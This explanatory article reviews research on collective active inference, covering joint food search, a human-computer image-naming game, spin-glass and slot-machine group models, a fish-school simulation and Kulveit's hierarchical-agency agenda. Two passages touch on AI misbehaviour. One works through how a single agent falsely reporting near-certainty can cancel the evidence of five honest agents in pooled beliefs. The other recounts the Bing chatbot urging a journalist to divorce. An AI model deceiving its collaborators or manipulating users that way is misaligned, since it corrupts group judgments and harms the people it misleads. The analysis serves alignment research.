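Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor, none of whom worked with Heins on these studies, treat goals separately from beliefs. In *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence* (2021), two agents move around a ring of 60 cells looking for food, guided by a faint chemical signal. Each agent has a private target, and the two share another that is equally desirable. The researchers compared four versions of the agents: those that could infer each other's beliefs, those that could align their goals, those that could do both, and those that could do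 neither.

Kaufmann and colleagues report that each added ability improved the pair's performance, especially when what was best for one agent was also best for the pair. They also write that alignment "emerges endogenously" from the agents' interactions, a phrase that Friston and colleagues quote with approval. The agents weren't rewarded for cooperating, but Kaufmann and colleagues built in the capacity for goal alignment as a separate setting, and an agent could model its partner's mind with that setting off. They call the simulations exploratory and say they didn't design them to test hypotheses.

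### A test with people

People rarely appear in this literature except as an inspiration. One exception is *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2025), which draws on the free-energy principle and doesn't involve Heins. Each participant worked with a computer to sort ten images of notched circles into three categories. The person saw each circle's lightness, size and angle, while the computer received its lightness and color. Neither had enough information to sort the circles reliably alone.

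The partners took turns proposing a name (A, B or C) for each circle, which the other accepted or rejected, and they never exchanged probabilities. The computer used a rule from statistics called Metropolis-Hastings, which compares how well the proposed name and the current name fit the listener's own view of the circle. If the new name fits at least as well, the listener accepts it. If it fits only 40 percent as well, the listener accepts it 40 percent of the time. When both partners follow this rule for long enough, the names they settle on reflect what both have seen.

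The researchers recruited 90 people online and excluded those who were inactive or didn't follow the instructions, which left 69. Each pair played 200 turns. The computer accepted every name in one comparison group and rejected every name in the other. The scores below measure how closely each partner's final names matched those of an ideal observer with access to both views, where 1 is a perfect match.

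| Computer's rule | People | Computer's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolis-Hastings | 26 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Always accept | 20 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Always reject | 23 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The computer did far better with the Metropolis-Hastings rule than when it rejected everything, but this is a weak test because a computer that ignores its partner can't learn from it. The difference between using the rule and always accepting wasn't statistically significant, and neither were any of the differences between the people's scores. The experiment shows that a person and a machine can combine what they see by exchanging only names, but not that the machine needs this rule to do it.

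Nobody told the people about the rule, but they accepted names more often when the rule would have accepted them. In the fitted model, they accepted about 20 percent of names that the rule would always reject and 85 percent of those it would always accept.

The design also involves a small amount of double counting. Both partners saw how light each circle was, but the model treats their views as independent once the name is known, so lightness counts twice, even for the ideal observer.

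Okumura and colleagues write that the experiment doesn't establish alignment of values or goals, and they leave open whether the method would work with agents based on large language models.

### From small agents to language models

The agent teams that companies deploy in 2026 consist mainly of large language models, which none of these studies used. The simulated agents were simple programs in groups of two to 50, and the researchers gave them compatible models before they started. An engineer applying the results to a team of language models would have to account for these differences.

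Language models usually send each other text, and a message such as "the bug is probably in the login code" doesn't separate what the sender observed from what it assumed beforehand. Sharing likelihoods requires that separation. One could ask a model to state its evidence and its prior, but the answer might not describe how the model reached its conclusion.

Independence is also harder to achieve among copies of one language model, because they share the same training and may make the same mistakes for the same reasons. If ten copies agree, this could be much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent opinions.

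Çatal and colleagues assume "full and honest collaboration" and leave deception to future work. Simple pooling is very vulnerable to deception because it gives the most influence to whichever agent reports the most certainty. Suppose five honest agents have independent evidence and each puts the probability of danger at 0.8. Together, their odds are 1,024 to one that there is danger. A single agent that falsely reports a probability of 0.999 that there is no danger contributes odds of 999 to one against it, which brings the group to almost exactly even odds.

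## When a group of agents counts as one agent, in Heins's models and Kulveit's agenda

Friston and colleagues expect people and machines that share beliefs to form a larger intelligence. If that group is itself an agent, aligning each member may not be enough, because the group could have beliefs and goals that none of its members has. Heins has studied when a collective forms a group-level agent, meaning that it can be described as having its own generative model, beliefs and actions. Jan Kulveit, who leads an alignment research group at Charles University in Prague, argues that researchers lack the mathematics to describe how such a group and its members affect each other.

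### Deriving the group's beliefs from its members'

Some proponents of active inference hold that any group of active-inference agents must itself form a larger active-inference agent, so that the world consists of agents at every scale. Heins, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Spin glass systems as collective active inference*, checked this in a case simple enough to solve exactly. A spin glass is a network of two-state units that influence each other. Physicists first used such networks to describe magnets.

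In this version each unit is an agent that points up or down and sees which way its neighbors point. It assumes that there is a hidden state, roughly the prevailing direction, and that each neighbor is a noisy sign of it. By Bayes's rule, its probability that the hidden state is "up" is

P(up) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(ζ + γD)))

where D is the number of neighbors pointing up minus the number pointing down, γ is the coupling (how far the agent trusts its neighbors), and ζ is its prior leaning. Take an agent with no leaning, a coupling of 0.5, two neighbors up and one down. D is 1, so the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The agent then points up with probability 0.73 and down otherwise, and its neighbors see the result.

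Physicists already used this same probability formula in Glauber dynamics, a standard method that resets one unit of a spin glass at a time. Each arrangement of the units has an energy, which is lower when positively coupled neighbors agree. Over a long run, each arrangement occurs with a frequency proportional to exp(−energy). With two agents and a coupling of 0.5, the energy is −0.5 when they agree and 0.5 when they disagree. Each agreeing arrangement is therefore e, or about 2.7, times as common as each disagreeing one, and the agents agree 73 percent of the time.

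If the couplings can differ from pair to pair, the network is a Boltzmann machine, an early kind of neural network that makes inferences by sampling. When someone holds a few units fixed, the others visit each of their possible arrangements in proportion to its probability given the fixed units. The group then does Bayesian inference about the joint state of its free units, while each unit has only a belief about its own neighborhood.

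Heins and colleagues emphasize how easily this match breaks:

- The agents have to take turns. If the two agents in the example always update at the same moment, each responds to where the other used to be, and in the long run they agree only half the time, like two tossed coins.
- The members of each pair have to trust each other equally.
- Each agent has to assume a single hidden state behind all its neighbors. The match fails for agents that model each neighbor's beliefs separately, as they do in Heins's echo-chamber simulations.

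People and software agents often act at the same time and trust each other unequally, so few real groups would qualify.

Even when the match is exact, the group isn't an active-inference agent, because it makes inferences but doesn't choose actions. Heins and colleagues write that this conflicts with the "all the way down" claim, for which they cite papers by Friston and Ramstead, the white paper's first two authors. Their result doesn't rule out group-level agents in other systems. De Vries's *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) argues that coupled agents can form a higher-level agent under suitable conditions. The paper illustrates this with a team of football-playing robots but gives no benchmark results.

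### Fitting a model to the group's behavior

When researchers can't derive a group's model, they can try to estimate it from the group's behavior, much as psychologists estimate a person's traits from their choices in a game. *As One and Many* (Waade, Olesen and colleagues, 2025, with Heins as corresponding author) did this for simulated groups playing a slot machine with three arms. One arm gave the preferred outcome 80 percent of the time, and the other two gave it 20 percent. The members knew these odds from the start, so they had nothing to learn.

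A simple program passed each outcome to the group's members, 4 to 100 active-inference agents, and each voted for an arm. Another program then chose an arm at random, with probability proportional to its votes. Using only the group's outcomes and choices, the researchers fitted the same kind of model that the members used. They estimated a single parameter, action precision, which is how reliably an agent takes the option it considers best. An agent with a precision of zero chooses at random.

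| Experiment | Estimated precision of the group |
|---|---|
| Identical members | Same as the members' |
| Members with different precisions | Rises with their average, but less than proportionally |
| Most popular arm always wins | Rises much faster than the members' average, especially in large groups |
| Members want different outcomes | Much lower |

The third experiment shows how a group can have a trait that its members lack. Suppose each of 100 members votes for the best arm 60 percent of the time and otherwise splits evenly between the other two. A group that follows one randomly drawn vote also picks the best arm 60 percent of the time, but a group that follows the most popular vote almost always picks it. An observer would conclude that this second group is far more decisive than any of its members. The exact precision estimates for such groups mean little, though, because the method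 can't distinguish one high precision from another once behavior is nearly deterministic.

The fourth experiment matters more for alignment. Each member pursued what it wanted, but their votes conflicted, and in the fitted model the group appeared as a single agent that often failed to pick its best option. A group of careless members who all want the same thing could produce the same estimate as a group of careful members in conflict. Waade and colleagues mention that an agent with no preferences would also look imprecise. Anyone using this method to monitor a team of AI systems would need a richer model to tell disagreement from noise.

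The researchers also placed the boundary around the group by hand, and they write that the method needs a clearly defined boundary. Such a boundary may be hard to find in a company whose staff and AI agents deal directly with outsiders all day.

### Reading beliefs into a school of fish

In the October 2026 paper, Heins starts from members that have no beliefs. The simulation is based on a 2013 model of golden shiners, small fish that prefer dim water but can't individually sense which way it gets darker. Each simulated fish swims faster in brighter water and follows simple rules for staying near its neighbors and facing the same way. Fish on the darker side of the school slow down, which changes the relative positions of the fish and turns the school toward the dark.

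Heins asks what inference this behavior could amount to. Suppose two fish are 5 units apart on an east–west line, the eastern one is swimming slower by 1, and fish slow down by 2 for each unit of darkness. Darkness must then rise by about 0.5 from the western fish to the eastern one, or 0.1 per unit of distance. Estimating how darkness changes from north to south requires a third fish off that line. Heins divides the school into four overlapping patches, estimates the gradient in each, and pools the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Mathematically, this pooling is belief sharing, but the patches are part of the analysis and the fish send no messages.

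Heins simulated schools of seven sizes, from 4 to 256 fish, 64 times each. The cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients measures how well they agree. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the school as a whole, the cosine averaged 0.97 with 64 fish but 0.54 with 256, because a large school covers water in which the gradient points in different directions. When Heins shuffled the speeds among nearby fish in schools of 64, the agreement fell almost to zero, so the estimate depends on which fish is swimming at which speed.

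The estimates of uncertainty are less trustworthy. In a well-calibrated model, the squared error would on average equal the stated variance. Within patches, the ratio of error to variance passed 1 at 32 fish and reached 2.98 at 128, based on 16 runs per size. Pooling made the overconfidence worse. In schools of 64, a region that should have contained the true gradient 95 percent of the time did so only 47 percent of the time. Some of this came from counting fish twice where patches overlap, but assigning each fish to one patch raised the figure only to 53 percent. Pooling also wrongly assumes that the whole school faces a single gradient.

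Heins also compares the estimate with how the school moves, because an accurate estimate doesn't show that the school uses it. One could estimate the wind from the way a forest sways without concluding that the forest has a belief about the wind. A heading that combines the estimated gradient with the school's previous direction predicts its next movement better than chance, and best for small schools. The accuracy of these headings accounts for about 90 percent of the variation between group sizes in how much darkness the schools found.

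That last figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it comes from a straight line fitted across seven group sizes, using the same runs Heins had used to select the model. Heins lists a test on new simulations as future work. A more direct test, also not yet done, would identify the physical quantities in the school that encode the belief and check whether they change as Bayesian inference requires. Heins adds that the choice of patches affects the results, and that only tests in other systems would show how far the account extends beyond fish that slow down in the dark. The paper's main text doesn't discuss AI safety.

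### Kulveit's case for a theory of hierarchical agency

In *Hierarchical Agency*, an edited conversation with the language model Claude, Kulveit (2024) approaches groups from the perspective of AI alignment. Kulveit had discussed much of the same material earlier that year in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan.

For Kulveit, an agent is anything whose behavior can be described briefly in terms of goals and beliefs. "The cat is chasing the mouse" is much shorter than a physical description of the cat. Often both a whole and its parts can be described this way, as with a company and its employees. Kulveit calls this hierarchical agency. Game theory describes relations between agents at the same level, such as two rival companies. In *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group*, Kulveit's group calls these relations "horizontal" and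 says there is no comparably good theory of "vertical" relations, those between a whole and its parts.

Kulveit wants a theory with several features that existing mathematics offers only in part:

- **The same kind of object at every level.** Social choice theory treats voters as agents, but what comes out of the vote is typically something else, such as a contract.
- **Influence in both directions.** Traders affect a market and the market affects them, but Kulveit thinks that buying and selling captures too little of how agents interact.
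- **Goals about other levels.** A company may want its employees to be more loyal. Kulveit says that Cartesian frames, a formal way of separating an agent from its environment, can't express this because the objects in it have no goals.
- **A way to recognize exploitation.** The theory should distinguish a whole that takes agency away from its parts from one that gives them more.

Kulveit's example of exploitation is a cult whose members have lost some of their agency to the group. Comparing preferences would reveal nothing wrong, because the members approve of what they do and their preferences match the cult's. In a family that works well, by contrast, both the family and its members can do more than they could otherwise. Kulveit hopes a good theory could define what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts.

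The argument that alignment needs such a theory begins with conflicting wishes. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, once tried to persuade a New York Times journalist to get divorced. Most people saw this as blatant misalignment. Kulveit doesn't dispute that, but points out that the journalist may have wanted a juicy interview, and got one, and that Microsoft had asked the model to be engaging. When a system tries to satisfy many conflicting wishes, almost anything it does will fit some of them. Developers therefore need to specify how it should resolve the conflicts, and how people's wishes may change in the process.

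Kulveit also worries about companies and states, which treat people fairly well partly because they depend on human thinking. If they moved most of that thinking to AI, they could continue as agents while the people in them lost their bargaining power. Kulveit compares this to countries rich in oil or diamonds, which tend to be less democratic because their governments depend less on their citizens. Filan objected that Norway and Australia are resource-rich democracies. Kulveit replied that such countries typically had decent institutions first. If the analogy holds, people would need to secure their position before AI does most of the thinking.

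Kulveit finds active inference a more promising starting point than other mathematics, partly because it expresses beliefs and goals as the same type of thing, but cautions, "I would not claim we are there yet". Kulveit compares the theory to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, still messy and unfinished, and the ambition to explain everything with the free-energy principle may be too bold. Preferences are a particular difficulty because, in the basic theory, an agent's only drive is to make its surroundings more predictable unless prior preferences are added.

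### Doubts about the hierarchical frame

Kulveit calls the theory a moonshot, and few people work on anything like it. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?*, part of a survey of AI safety research, lists Kulveit among those developing alternatives to aligning individual agents. It estimates that the whole area has five to ten full-time-equivalent researchers.

One reviewer of Kulveit's post on the Alignment Forum agreed that researchers should work out when a system of agents counts as a single agent, but was "not entirely sold" on the hierarchical frame. The reviewer sketched a test in which a choice shows intent if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it the single best option. Suppose two players can each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both toss. Each player's choice passes the test, because tossing is best for someone who expects the other to outguess any definite choice.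 The pair's joint choice fails because two tosses make all four results equally likely, so their value is the average of the four, and choosing the best result directly is always at least as good. This is another case where a group of agents doesn't count as an agent itself.

Other readers questioned whether the frame fits a single mind. One commented that describing a person as a collection of agents isn't very useful, and expected the same of the first general AI systems. Filan was also unsure about this picture of psychology. The objection doesn't affect Kulveit's argument about companies and states, whose members are clearly agents.

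### How far Heins's results meet Kulveit's requirements

Heins's October paper doesn't cite Kulveit. The two are linked indirectly through Tomáš Gavenčiak, a member of Kulveit's group, who wrote the proposal on aligned structure-learning agents with Lancelot Da Costa, who has also written papers with Heins. This link isn't evidence that Heins and Kulveit have influenced each other, and the comparison below is an outside interpretation that neither has endorsed.

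| Requirement | Spin glass | Slot-machine groups | Fish school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs at two levels | Yes | Yes | School only |
| Same kind of agent at both levels | No, the group doesn't act | Yes, by design | No, the fish have no beliefs |
| Conflict between the whole and its parts | No | No, only among members | No |
| A whole that changes its parts' goals | No | No | No |

The spin-glass derivation is more concrete than anything in Kulveit's agenda, because it gives an exact formula linking how much the members trust each other to what the group infers. The slot-machine study comes closest to the theory Kulveit wants, with the same kind of model for the group and its members. But its members disagree only with each other, which Kulveit would call a horizontal conflict. A vertical conflict would require the group to have a goal that its members oppose. The members receive the outcome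 of each choice, but it never changes what they want.

Researchers could extend that study by letting the group's choices gradually change its members' preferences while fitting models to both the group and its members. They might still be unable to recognize a cult, because once the members had come to want what the group wants, their fitted models would look just like those of volunteers who had wanted it all along. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know how the members acquired their preferences, or what would happen if they tried to leave.
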